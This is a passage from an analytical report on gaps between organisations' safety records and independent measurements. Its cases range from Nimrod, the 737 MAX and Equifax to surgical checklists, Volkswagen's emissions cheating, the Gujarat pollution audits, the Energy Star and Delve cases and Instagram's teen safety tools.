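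These flaws were much older than the safety case. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* traces them to design decisions in 1969, 1979 and 1989, so the newest was about 12 years old when the analysts began. The Nimrod had been flying for 30 years, and the people involved widely assumed that it was "safe anyway". When everyone already accepts a conclusion, people writing a safety case can easily treat their job as documenting it. Rae and Alexander list this kind of strong prior belief among the conditions for probative blindness.

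The broken link was again the one from condition to measurement, because the analysis missed the fire risks. Haddon-Cave called the document "virtually worthless as a safety tool". Even if the analysis had identified the risks, a later link might have failed, because changing an aircraft in service means grounding it, paying for the work and admitting that crews have been flying with the fault, whereas changing a design on paper costs little.

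Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reports that he saw problems in a significant proportion of the ministry's safety cases, not only the Nimrod's. Lord Cullen, a judge who led an inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London, had already said that safety cases were meant to help people think about risk and were not "an end in themselves". Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes Cullen and describes the Nimrod safety case as a paperwork exercise when it should have been an analysis.

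Critics of safety cases can use this history to argue that the format itself is at fault, because people who must argue that a system is safe have an incentive to collect evidence on one side. Defenders can reply that the Nimrod team did the work badly and that a competent team would have found the duct. The first explanation calls for a new method and the second for better analysts, but one failed safety case is not enough to show which is right. Haddon-Cave favoured reform over abolition, and in a *Nimrod Review* statement (2009) he welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. More money may not be enough, since the consultancy fees alone for a second Nimrod safety case came to more than £3 million, according to Human Factors 101.

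### The 737 MAX and Equifax: measures that failed silently

The Boeing 737 MAX has two sensors that measure its angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. If their readings disagree, one sensor is probably faulty, and a cockpit alert is supposed to warn the pilots. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, certified this alert as a standard feature, but it worked only on aircraft whose airlines had also chosen an optional display. Business Jet Traveler reports a congressional finding that the alert did not work on about 80 percent of the fleet.

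Both sensors could send their readings, but on most aircraft the display showed no alert when the readings disagreed. Pilots could not have noticed this fault in normal flight, because the display was blank in the same place whether the alert was not working or the sensors agreed.

Some people at Boeing knew about the faulty alert. HeraldNet's *Lawmakers rip Boeing and FAA for roles in flawed Max* reports that the company drafted a notice to customers about it but never sent it. The fault mattered because a flight-control system called MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a false sensor reading. A Lion Air MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019, killing all 157. Indonesian investigators listed the missing alert as a factor in the Lion Air crash.

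A working alert might not have saved either aircraft, because the pilots would still have had to recognise the problem and respond. Business Jet Traveler mentions a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, although federal guidelines assume a response within four. An alert might have been more useful earlier, if it had prompted mechanics to replace a bad sensor between flights. The congressional report, from the Democratic majority on the House transportation committee, blamed other failures as well as the alert. The passage quoted in Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020) describes a series of faulty technical assumptions, a lack of openness by Boeing's managers and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA.

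Equifax, one of the three large American credit-reporting companies, had installed a device that inspected its network traffic for signs of an attack. To read encrypted traffic, the device needed a valid digital certificate, a file that lets computers prove their identity to each other. When the certificate expired and nobody replaced it, the device let encrypted traffic through without inspecting it, so its output no longer showed whether that traffic contained signs of an attack.

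Two other safeguards at Equifax had failed by then. In March 2017 a US government team warned of a flaw in Apache Struts, a common tool for building websites. According to *Data Protection* (2018), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, Equifax circulated the warning using an out-of-date mailing list, so the people who should have fixed the flaw never received it. A week later Equifax scanned its network but missed the flaw on the website where consumers dispute errors in their credit reports. A checklist could still have truthfully recorded both the circulation of the warning and the scan as complete.

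Attackers used the flaw from 13 May. They ran about 9,000 database queries and took personal information on at least 145.5 million people in the United States, removing it in small amounts over encrypted connections. On 29 July, about 76 days after the attack began, an administrator making routine checks replaced the expired certificate. The device began inspecting the traffic again, and the administrator recognised signs of an intrusion. Equifax blocked several of the addresses involved, and took the website offline the next day.

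This is close to an experiment on whether the device could detect the attack. The attack had gone undetected for more than two months, and it was detected soon after the administrator restored the inspection. The attackers may have been unusually active that day, but the simplest explanation is that the device worked when it could read the traffic. Investigators can rarely make such a clean comparison, because an accident usually destroys the system before anyone can repair the measure and try again.

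GAO and the House Oversight Committee's Republican staff agree that the device could not inspect encrypted traffic during the attack, but they differ on how long this had been the case. GAO puts the expiry about 10 months before the breach. The committee staff put it 19 months before Equifax discovered the breach, in a passage that IT World Canada's *Congress report* quotes. When both are counted from the discovery, they still differ by about six months. GAO relied on Equifax's account and did not verify it independently, while SiliconANGLE (2018) reports that Equifax disputed many of the committee staff's findings.

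A device that loses its certificate can also be set to block all the traffic it cannot read. Engineers call this failing closed, and letting the traffic through failing open. If the Equifax device had failed closed, the website would probably have stopped working and someone would have fixed the certificate within hours. A company might still prefer to fail open so that a clerical lapse doesn't shut down its services, but it then needs another way to learn that the inspection has stopped. The House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018) reports that Equifax had more than 300 expired certificates, including 79 for monitoring business-critical parts of its network.

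### How long the faults lasted and what could have exposed them

The faults lasted for very different lengths of time, but in each case a fairly simple check could have exposed the problem before anyone was harmed. The dates for the 737 MAX run from its first airline flight in May 2017 (House Transportation Committee, 2020) to its grounding in March 2019.

| Case | How long the fault lasted | A check that could have exposed it |
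|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Over 2 hours during the accident; the light's design was older | During a shutdown, hold the valve open, send the signal to close and watch the light |
| Texas City | Several years, with no exact starting date | Set the injury rate beside pipe thickness and the number of overdue tests |
| Nimrod | 18 months after the safety case was complete; 17 to 37 years for the design flaws | Ask engineers who have not read the safety case to look for fire risks on the aircraft |
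| 737 MAX | About 22 months | On the ground, feed two different sensor readings to an aircraft without the optional display |
| Equifax | Between about 12 and 19 months | Send a harmless imitation of an attack over an encrypted connection |

For Three Mile Island, the 737 MAX and Equifax, the check is to change the condition and look for a response. Reading documents more carefully would not have worked as well for the valve light or the cockpit alert, because the documents described what the designers intended. At Texas City and Equifax, however, much of the evidence was in the companies' own records of late equipment tests and expired certificates. Such measures need periodic testing, since the Equifax device could have passed a single check the day before its certificate expired.

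### Hindsight and selection by outcome

Investigators know the outcome, which makes the broken link look more obvious than it was. Someone reading about Three Mile Island today knows which of the hundred alarms mattered, but the operators had to work it out while the alarms were sounding. Haddon-Cave's claim that a proper safety case would have prevented the loss of XV230 has a similar weakness. It holds only if careful analysts would have noticed the duct, the ministry would have paid to change it, and the change would have come in time. All of this is plausible, but nobody can check what would have happened between 2001 and 2006.

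Warnings written before an accident are better evidence, because the people who wrote them did not know what would happen. The Babcock & Wilcox engineer's memo is one such warning. Boeing's unsent notice at least shows that people in the company knew the alert was faulty. A major study of reactor safety from the mid-1970s had found that small leaks like the one at Three Mile Island were much more likely than the large ones the NRC concentrated on. Based on its figures, people could have expected an accident of this kind within the roughly 400 reactor-years that American plants had already run.

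But investigators find these warnings by searching backwards from the accident. A large company or regulator receives many worried memos, and most of the predicted disasters never happen. Unless we know how many similar warnings were wrong, it is hard to say how seriously a sensible manager should have taken the one that was right.

Inquiries also begin only after something has gone wrong. Suppose 300 of 1,000 plants have a broken alarm, and the alarm makes no difference to safety. If 1 percent of the plants have an accident, investigators will visit ten plants and find a broken alarm in about three. They may well name it as a contributing factor each time. If a broken alarm instead triples the risk, there will be about 16 accidents, nine of them at plants with a broken alarm. To tell these situations apart, investigators would need to know how many plants without accidents also have broken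 alarms, and they do not set out to count those.

The alert was missing from about 80 percent of the 737 MAX fleet, so a crashed aircraft would have lacked it about four times out of five even if the alert had no effect on safety. Its absence from the Lion Air aircraft is therefore weak evidence by itself that the missing alert contributed to the crash. The argument that it did depends on what the crew or the mechanics would have done with the information.

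Some inquiries find broken measures that had not yet caused a disaster, though only within the organisation under investigation. The Baker panel's consultants found that BP had failed to learn from near misses at all five of its American refineries, although only Texas City had suffered the explosion. Most of the 79 expired monitoring certificates at Equifax had no known part in the theft. Nimrods flew for decades with the hot-air duct. These examples suggest that a decoupled measure can go a long time without causing visible harm, which may be why people leave it in place.

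## Comparisons of safety records with independent measurement

Accident inquiries cover only organisations where something has already gone wrong. Researchers can study ordinary operation by independently measuring events that an organisation has recorded and calculating the gap between its records and their measurements.

To compare a reported figure with a measured one, both have to describe the same thing. If a hospital's log covers a whole year and an observer comes only on quiet mornings, part of the gap may come from when the observer visited. If a nurse ticks a checklist item once someone has checked it, and the observer counts it only when someone says it aloud, part of the gap comes from the difference in definitions. Surgical checklists illustrate both problems well because researchers in several countries have compared checklist records with independent observations.

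### Surgical checklists in the notes and in the operating theatre

The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. The surgical team goes through its 19 items in stages, before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the theatre. Team members confirm the patient's identity and the planned operation, introduce themselves by name and role, and check that the patient has had antibiotics if needed. Many hospitals keep a record of these checks, usually as ticks made by a nurse.

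Brown, Bermingham and colleagues (2021), in *Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!*, compared audited patient notes with direct observation at their own hospital. The audit showed 100 percent compliance with the checklist, but observers who watched operations found 3.5 percent. The reporting gap was 96.5 percentage points, and anyone who relied on the notes would have had no reason to investigate further.

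Compliance rates depend heavily on what observers count as compliance, so a rate of 3.5 percent does not necessarily mean that staff ignored the checklist. In *Multifaceted interventions improve adherence to the surgical checklist*, Rogers, Kao and colleagues (2014) had trained observers monitor a 14-point check before the first cut at a children's hospital in Texas. In the first year, teams completed 30 percent of the points, but none of the 144 operations had all 14 done correctly. A year later, teams completed 78 percent of the points, but only 19 percent of operations had all 14 done correctly.

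For *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (2025), Møller, Sørensen and colleagues filmed 45 gynaecological operations in one Copenhagen theatre and compared the recordings with the electronic records of the same operations. When reviewing the video, they counted a checklist item as done if at least one person said it aloud at the right time. On average, 89 percent of the items were marked complete in the records, but 47 percent were done on video.

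The records were much more accurate about whether the team had paused at all. The records and the video both showed the first two pauses in every operation. The records showed the last pause in 93 percent of operations, and the video showed it in 80 percent. A hospital that audited only the pauses would have found little or no discrepancy, although teams were skipping about half of the checks the pauses were meant for. The pause before the first cut typically lasted about 40 seconds.

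Part of the 42-point difference may be harmless, because the researchers would have counted a nurse's silent check of the oxygen monitor as missed. The pattern of the ticks is harder to explain as harmless, because it looks as if staff often filled in whole blocks at once. In 31 of the 45 operations, they had ticked nearly the whole first phase, and 12 of its 15 items were always ticked. In the other 14 operations, five of the same items were never ticked. Staff who ticked each item as they finished it would probably have left a more scattered pattern.

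| Where | Complete in the records | Complete when observed | Reporting gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital in Adelaide | 100% | 3.5% | 96.5 points |
| Several Australian hospitals | 86% | 27% | 59 points |
| One theatre in Copenhagen | 89% | 47% | 42 points |

The middle row comes from *Use of surgical safety checklists in Australian operating theatres* (2017). The records are too favourable in every case, but the sizes of the gaps are not comparable because each group of researchers defined completion differently. Staff in New Zealand also rated their own use of the checklist more leniently than outside observers did, according to *Improving the quality of administration of the Surgical Safety Checklist* (2018). In *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (2014), Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues interviewed 51 nurses,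 surgeons and anaesthetists, and concluded that staff often documented the checklist as complete when it was not.

These studies probably do not give a fair estimate of the average hospital. Researchers are more likely to send observers where they suspect a problem, and journals may be more likely to publish a gap of 96 points than a gap of two. But the staff usually knew that someone was watching. In Copenhagen everyone in the theatre had agreed in writing to the filming, so their ordinary habits may have been worse than the video showed.

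Hospitals can narrow the gap by changing what staff do. Brown and colleagues describe how the Adelaide hospital replaced its paper form with a reusable laminated one, ran an education campaign for all the professions involved, coached particular staff and changed the process in response to their complaints. Compliance rose from 3.5 to 63 percent over five rounds of observation. The Texas hospital held safety workshops, let staff help write their own checklist and issued report cards. After two years, staff carried out the checklist fully correctly in 61 percent of operations. Neither project had a comparison group, and some of the improvement may have come from teams learning what the observers were looking for. The paper audit in Adelaide could not have shown any improvement because it had started at 100 percent.

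### Ontario's checklist mandate

None of these comparisons shows whether patients were any safer. Researchers could test this in Ontario, Canada, because the province's health ministry required hospitals to publish their checklist compliance from July 2010, and nearly all of them adopted a checklist within about two years. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, asked every surgical hospital in the province when it had started using a checklist. For 101 hospitals, they then compared three months of operations before the checklist with three months after it, leaving out the three months on either side of the starting date.

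After June 2010, reported compliance across the province never fell below 98 percent, and in the first half of 2013 almost all of the 97 large community hospitals reported 99 or 100 percent. The hospitals supplied these figures themselves. Typically a nurse in the theatre decided whether the team had completed the checklist, and the hospital reported the total.

The patients did about as well as before. After adjustment for age, type of operation and other differences, the share who died in hospital or within 30 days fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent, and the share with complications fell from 3.86 to 3.82 percent. Neither change was statistically significant. No hospital had a significant change in deaths. Six had significantly fewer complications and three had significantly more.

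A result that is not statistically significant can still reflect a real effect. A fall of 0.06 percentage points over 106,370 operations would mean about 64 fewer deaths in three months, which would be well worth a few minutes of a surgical team's time. The study was too small to tell whether the fall was real or due to chance. Its range of uncertainty runs from about 20 percent fewer deaths to 3 percent more.

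The Ontario study could rule out an effect as large as the one in the WHO's own trial, published in 2009, which had made the checklist famous. In that trial, deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent and complications from 11 to 7 percent. The same proportional fall in deaths would have lowered Ontario's death rate from 0.71 to about 0.38 percent. WFSA's *Patient Safety* describes the trial, which compared over 3,000 patients before the checklist with nearly 4,000 after it, in hospitals in four richer and four poorer countries. The researchers also tracked six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics before the first cut, and saw teams carry them out more often. Ontario had records of nurses' ticks and patients' outcomes, but no such measurement of what teams did.

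The Hospitalist's *Surgical checklists failed to improve outcomes* reports on an editorial about the Ontario study by Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health. Leape thought the checklist probably failed because it "was not actually used". He cited a British study that found 55 percent compliance before surgery and 9 percent after it, and a Dutch study in which teams fully completed the checklist in only 39 percent of operations. He also thought three months was too short for an effect to appear, even if everyone had used the checklist properly.

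The Texas figures support his point about timing, because even with workshops and observers, only 19 percent of operations there were fully correct in the year after the first changes. But Urbach and colleagues got similar results when they tried longer and shorter periods, and hospitals that adopted the checklist early, presumably the keener ones, did no better than those that adopted it late.

In *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), a reply to their critics, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues remarked that few people had considered that the checklist might not work very well. Ontario's hospitals had been marking the surgical site, confirming the patient's identity and monitoring oxygen for years, so the checklist may have added little. They also doubted the earlier evidence, because the WHO trial and most of its successors compared hospitals before and after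 they adopted the checklist, with no control group, and because halving deaths would mean preventing more deaths than earlier researchers had thought perfect care could prevent.

The Dutch study shows how easily such evidence can mislead. Compared with patients treated before the checklist was introduced, patients had 77 percent lower odds of dying if their team completed it in full and 57 percent higher odds if their team skipped it. Skipping the checklist could hardly make an operation more dangerous than it was before the checklist existed. A better explanation is that teams skip it in emergencies, when patients die more often. The invented firm's record is misleading in the same way, because its faulty releases would have been held back with or without a review.

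So there are two explanations for Ontario. Either the teams did not really use the checklist, which is policy-practice decoupling, or they used it and it did little, which is means-ends decoupling. A little arithmetic shows why the data cannot settle the matter. If an unused checklist does nothing,

fall in deaths = share of operations with real use × fall in deaths when the team really uses it

Surgical deaths in Ontario fell by about 8.5 percent. This could mean that every team used the checklist and it prevented 8.5 percent of deaths, or that teams used it in only about 18 percent of operations and it prevented 47 percent of deaths in those, as in the WHO trial. Intermediate combinations of use and effectiveness would produce the same fall.

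Leape's explanation implies that hospitals reporting checklist use of 98 percent or more actually used it less than half the time. Even if the true fall was 20 percent, the most favourable figure in the range of uncertainty, real use would have been only about 43 percent, assuming the WHO trial was right about the checklist's effect. The findings from Adelaide and Copenhagen make such a gap quite believable, though it would be extraordinary in most statistics.

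If Leape is right, a health ministry should pay for training and observers, but if Urbach and colleagues are right, that money would do more good elsewhere. To find out, researchers would have had to watch a sample of Ontario's operations and record how often teams really used the checklist. Better still, the ministry could have introduced the checklist at hospitals in random order, as Urbach and colleagues recommend for such measures, but every hospital in the study already had it by the time anyone raised the question.

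### Volkswagen's diesel cars on rollers and on the road

A reporting gap can also exist when the official measurement is accurate. Before a car goes on sale in the United States, it has to pass a laboratory emissions test, in which it runs on rollers while a driver follows a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed, but from the 2009 model year the company had been installing software that recognised the test.

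In a September 2015 notice to Volkswagen, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) described how software in the company's cars detected emissions tests. The software tracked steering wheel position, speed, how long the engine had been running and air pressure. During a test on rollers, the driver hardly steers and the car's speed follows a published pattern. The software ran the pollution controls at full strength when the inputs matched a test and at reduced strength on the road, where the car produced up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and contribute to smog.

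The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on American roads with portable instruments that sampled the exhaust as the car drove. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports that a Volkswagen Jetta exceeded the limit for nitrogen oxides by a factor of 15 to 35, and a Volkswagen Passat by a factor of 5 to 20. Both cars had met the limit when tested on rollers in a Californian government laboratory.

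Hills, cold weather and hard acceleration all raise a diesel's emissions, so high readings on a road do not prove cheating. Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions. This was less convincing because the third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit under the same kind of testing. Volkswagen recalled its cars for a software update in December 2014, but Californian officials tested the updated cars and still found too much pollution. The officials also designed a driving pattern for the rollers that the software would not recognise. Regulators refused to approve Volkswagen's next diesels, and in September 2015 the company admitted what the software did.

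The control chain failed at its first link, from condition to measurement. The later links still worked, since a car that failed the test could not go on sale, but the test result no longer depended on how much the car would pollute in use. Even an honest laboratory would not have exposed the problem by repeating the official test, because the software would have recognised it again. Adelaide's auditors needed to check something other than the notes, and the engineers needed to test the car in conditions that its software could not recognise as a test.

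### The Gujarat audit experiment

Studies of checklists and cars found gaps between safety records and independent measurements, but did not show what would happen if those gaps were closed. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Gujarat required factories with a high potential to pollute to have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

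An auditor hired by the factory he inspects has a reason to be lenient. If he reports that the factory has broken the limit, it can hire someone else next year, and other factories may hear about it. Reporting a figure well within the limit keeps the client and can save him the cost of taking the measurement. A factory that wants a clean report can shop around for an auditor who will supply one cheaply, and an honest auditor who charges for real measurements loses business to him.

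The economists worked with the regulator and 473 plants, and assigned about half of them at random to a new system for two years. It differed from the old one in four ways:

- Assignment: auditors were no longer the plant's choice, and the researchers allocated them at random.
- Payment: a central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee.
- Rechecks: independent technical staff returned unannounced to repeat the measurement, with a 20 percent chance for any given reading.
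- Pay for accuracy: in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the rechecks.

If each reading has an independent 20 percent chance of being rechecked, an auditor who invents one reading will probably get away with it. If he invents ten, the chance that at least one is rechecked is 89 percent.

The economists compared auditors' readings in the control group, which remained under the old system, with independent measurements. They found that auditors had falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The reported readings clustered just below the limit, while the independent measurements were spread far more widely, with many above it.

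This kind of bunching is a useful warning sign because an investigator can find it from the records alone. Suppose the limit is 100 units, and a regulator has 60 readings between 90 and 100 but only four between 100 and 110. Emissions depend on fuel, weather and the age of the equipment, none of which changes abruptly at 100, so the two ranges should contain fairly similar numbers of readings. The most likely explanation is that someone lowered readings that were over the limit, or invented readings that would pass without looking suspiciously low.

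Reported readings just under the limit may also be accurate. Filters cost money to run, so a plant manager might run them just hard enough to stay under the limit, which would produce real emissions of 95. The records would look identical to false ones, and only an independent measurement can tell the two apart. In Gujarat, independent measurements contradicted the auditors' reports.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80 percent, which would bring a rate of 29 percent down to about 6 percent. Plants under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest fall compared with the typical spread between plants. The heaviest polluters accounted for most of the fall, which is consistent with the regulator keeping its harshest penalties for extreme cases. The researchers measured pollution in their own survey, so a change in how auditors filled in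 their forms cannot explain the fall.

The fall in pollution indicates that at least some plants expected to face consequences if an accurate report showed bad results. If the regulator had ignored the reports, as a company might ignore its reviewers' flags, more honest reports would have given plants little reason to clean up. Where the regulator does ignore reports, the same reform might make them more accurate without reducing pollution.

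Because plants entered the new system at random, the experiment is much stronger evidence of cause and effect than the before-and-after studies of checklists. But it tested the four changes as one package, so the results don't show how much each contributed. Perhaps the rechecks produced nearly all of the effect and would have made auditors honest even if plants had still chosen and paid them. Or perhaps the rechecks would have failed without central payment, because an auditor who depends on his clients might accept the risk of being caught. The extra visits alone may also have made some plants more careful.

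Pay for accuracy began only in the second year, but this only partly helps to separate its effect from those of the other parts. Any improvement from the first year to the second could have come from the new pay or from auditors having learned that the rechecks were real. To separate the parts, the economists would have needed to give plants different combinations of them. Pay for accuracy requires rechecks, which leaves 12 possible combinations, or about 39 plants for each. With so few plants, a moderate difference between two combinations would be hard to tell from chance.

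The experiment tested the four measures as a package, so it does not show how much each one contributed. Because the package worked, this matters little to a regulator that can adopt all four, but it does matter to one that can adopt only some. A government might find it easy to set up a central fund but impossible to stop industry from choosing its own auditors, and the experiment does not show whether the fund alone would help. People who propose audits of AI developers must also decide who selects and pays the auditor.

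### Independent access and a measurable condition

To find a reporting gap, researchers need a measurement that does not depend on the people who keep the record. In Adelaide, people other than the theatre staff carried out the paper audit, but they read the staff's own notes, so they could only repeat the staff's claim. Gujarat's auditors came from outside the plants but depended on the plants for their income. The Volkswagen case shows that the organisation must also be unable to tell when someone is measuring. The rechecks in Gujarat met this condition better than the observers in operating theatres, who were in plain sight.

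This kind of access often depends on permission. Surgeons let researchers film them, and a court or regulator can order a factory to grant access, but an ordinary buyer can seldom observe the process that the supplier's records describe. The West Virginia engineers did not face this problem, because anyone can obtain a car and drive it.

An outsider must also be able to measure the condition while it is happening. An engineer can measure smoke in a chimney in an afternoon, and two engineers will roughly agree. Many safety measures concern things that are harder to measure, such as whether a reviewer thought seriously about a risk, so researchers have to rely on a visible sign instead. In Copenhagen, Møller and colleagues wanted to know whether staff were paying attention during the checklist, so they counted how many people in the room had stopped doing other things. On average 76 percent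 had, though some of them may still not have been paying attention.

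## Undercover and hands-on tests of labels, certificates and safety settings

Outsiders can test a safety measure without inside access by giving it something it should stop. A tester might apply for an energy label for an appliance that doesn't exist, or open a social media account posing as a 13-year-old and search for material the platform says it blocks. If the label arrives or the material appears, the measure has failed at least once, regardless of the company's records.

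In this design, the tester creates the problem that reviewers should catch. People could argue about whether firm A's 12 flagged releases were dangerous, but an investigator who has invented an appliance knows that it saves no energy. An approval is therefore easy to interpret, but a refusal is harder because reviewers may have rejected the application over a missing form without noticing the real problem.

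### Energy Star labels for products that did not exist

Energy Star is the US government's label for energy-efficient products, and in 2010 the EPA and the Department of Energy ran it together. At the time, federal agencies generally had to buy products with this label or a similar designation, and the government had set aside nearly $300 million for state rebates on labelled appliances.

For GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010), investigators set up four fake manufacturers with websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones. All four became Energy Star partners within two weeks and could download the label before they had any approved products. The investigators then submitted 20 invented products for certification. The programme certified 15, rejected two and had not responded about the other three when the investigation ended.

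One of the 15 was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. Its efficiency figures were plausible, so an automated system approved it, and EPA officials agreed that probably nobody had read the description. A "room air cleaner" was approved in 11 days, although the picture on its maker's website showed a space heater with a feather duster attached. Officials questioned a claim that a dehumidifier was 20 percent more efficient than any rival, but accepted an email that only confirmed the figure.

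The programme required independent verification for only four of the 20 products, and both rejections came from that group.

| | Certified | Rejected | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent verification required | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Manufacturer's word sufficient | 14 | 0 | 2 |

The application for one rejected product, a ventilating fan, named a real testing organisation. Officials contacted the organisation and learned that it had never tested the fan. The air cleaner also had to meet an outside laboratory's safety standard, but officials took the manufacturer's word that it did instead of checking with the laboratory.

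All 20 of GAO's applications contained figures good enough for the label, so GAO did not find out whether the programme would refuse a product with poor figures. The label probably did depend on the number in the form, but applicants could type any number they chose, so the control chain broke between the product's actual condition and its measurement. The programme approved 15 of the 17 applications it answered, or 88 percent. Even if it approved every real, efficient product, being real and efficient would have raised the chance of approval by only about 12 percentage points.

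These figures do not show how many labels in the shops were false, because the investigators, unlike most manufacturers, had no reputation to protect. Officials also pointed to safeguards that apply after a product goes on sale, such as spot tests and complaints from competitors. GAO did not test these safeguards, and competitors' complaints had already led the Department of Energy to act against LG over some of its refrigerators. But earlier inspectors had found no robust process for testing products on the market, and such safeguards work only after people have bought the product.

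The two agencies had announced plans for more testing before the report appeared. In April 2010, a month after the report, the EPA ended automated approval and began requiring laboratory reports. Since 2011 it has required an independent body to certify each product before the manufacturer may use the label, and these bodies retest a sample of labelled products every year. Manufacturers still choose and pay the certifier, as Gujarat's factories did with their auditors under the old system there.

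### A fruit net presented as an implant

In the European Union, private companies known as notified bodies decide whether riskier medical devices may carry the CE mark, which a manufacturer needs to sell them. The Dutch television reporter Jet Schouten took the netting that mandarin oranges are sold in, wrote it up as a mesh implant to support the pelvic organs, and won preliminary approval for it. Her test became widely known in November 2018 through the Implant Files, an investigation of medical devices by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists.

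As with the alarm clock, the reviewers assessed a file. They had no independent measurement to distinguish a net from a surgical mesh if the applicant described both in the same terms. The evidence is weaker than in the Energy Star case because the approval was only preliminary, and a later stage might have required a factory visit or a sample. Stricter European rules for medical devices, which took effect in 2021, require notified bodies to make unannounced visits to manufacturers.

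### The allegations against Delve

Companies that buy software often ask the seller for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on the seller's internal controls. These reports cover subjects such as security, availability and privacy, according to Lazzarotti's *The Delve Scandal*. A "Type II" report also covers whether the controls worked in practice over a period of time. Delve, an American start-up founded in 2023, sells software that it says gets firms through such audits in days.

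On 18 March 2026 an anonymous writer, Deepdelver (2026), accused Delve of faking the process. The writer claims to work for a former client and alleges in *Delve* that the company wrote the auditors' conclusions itself, supplied evidence of board meetings and tests that never took place, and used audit firms that signed whatever they received. Some of the evidence comes from files that leaked in December 2025. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, confirmed to customers at the time that human error had exposed a document with links to draft audit reports, and the dispute is over how to interpret those drafts.

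Deepdelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports among the files and found the same sentence about scanning devices, word for word, in 493 of them. This is fairly weak evidence, because firms that adopt the same template policies will have similar descriptions. Matching conclusions are stronger evidence, because an auditor is supposed to reach them separately for each client. All 259 Type II reports reportedly stated that the same four controls could not be tested because nothing had happened to trigger them, and the sentence about security incidents was missing the same word every time. Some drafts contained the auditor's verdict before the client had described its own company.

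One of the four conclusions was that there had been no significant changes in people, roles or responsibilities. If each client independently had a 95 percent chance of going three months without such a change, the chance that all 259 would do so is less than one in 500,000. Copying is a much better explanation. But these were drafts, and an auditor could have corrected the text before signing. Comparing the drafts with the signed reports and the auditors' working papers would show whether anyone did. Even if a report was copied, that does not show whether the client's security was good or bad.

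The post also describes something close to a hands-on test. According to Deepdelver, new customers could publish a "trust page" listing their security measures before doing any work, and the list stayed the same after they had finished. If that is accurate, the page did not depend on the customer's security. But Deepdelver has an interest in blaming Delve, having admitted that their own firm adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate and kept quiet when those policies helped it win business.

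Delve denies the allegations. In December Kaushik told customers that their reports were valid and the accusations were false. After the post appeared, he said it relied on "fabricated claims, cherry-picked screenshots, and data taken out of context", according to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026). By early April Delve had left Y Combinator, the investment programme that had backed it. Its co-founder Selin Kocalar described this as "parting ways".

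Delve also promised to drop substandard audit firms and offer customers free new audits, according to a summary of press reports by Observatorio Global UDLAP. Delve said its document templates were only starting points, and Kaushik admitted that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards. This admission is as consistent with careless auditing as with fraud. Neither the admission nor the break with Y Combinator is a finding by a court or a professional body. In May 2026 the American accountants' institute, the AICPA, issued guidance for accountants who review other firms' SOC 2 work. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* links the guidance to the rising number of SOC 2 audits, not to any one company.

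### Instagram's tools for teenagers

Social media companies often announce safety features. Ma, Geissler and colleagues (2025) collected 352 press releases and safety-related blog posts that YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat and Meta (Facebook and Instagram) published between 2019 and 2024. Anyone with a phone can check whether such features work.

In 2025 Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research project at New York University and Northeastern University, tested Instagram's safety features with Arturo Béjar, a former head of safety engineering at Facebook. The results appeared that September in Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises*, a report by child-safety campaigners. The team tested 47 of the 53 safety announcements listed on Meta's website. The researchers created teenagers' accounts with the default settings and tested them immediately and again two weeks later. They used other accounts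 to pose as parents, and as adults or teenagers trying to make unwanted contact. They recorded their screens throughout.

They gave each tool one of three ratings:

- Red, 30 tools: Meta had removed the tool, or a user could get round it by accident or with less than three minutes' effort.
- Yellow, 9 tools: the tool was effective as described but had a limitation, such as being off by default or reducing harm without preventing it.
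- Green, 8 tools: the tool was effective, prevented harm, was on by default and made the wider community safer.

News reports usually said that only eight tools worked. By the rubric's own wording, 17 of the 47 were effective as described, though nine of those fell short of a stricter standard that Meta had not necessarily promised to meet. The red group also mixes different kinds of problems. Testers could not get nine tools to appear at all, but Meta told the BBC that it had moved features such as the "Take a Break" reminder elsewhere (*Instagram teen accounts still show suicide content, study claims*). If a reminder still exists under another name, the fault is more in Meta's list of tools than in its protection of teenagers.

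Other red ratings are harder to dispute. Fairplay reports that marking a post "not interested" had no discernible effect, and Instagram kept recommending similar content. In March 2025, adults could also message teenagers who did not follow them, which Meta had said was impossible. Meta appears to have fixed this later.

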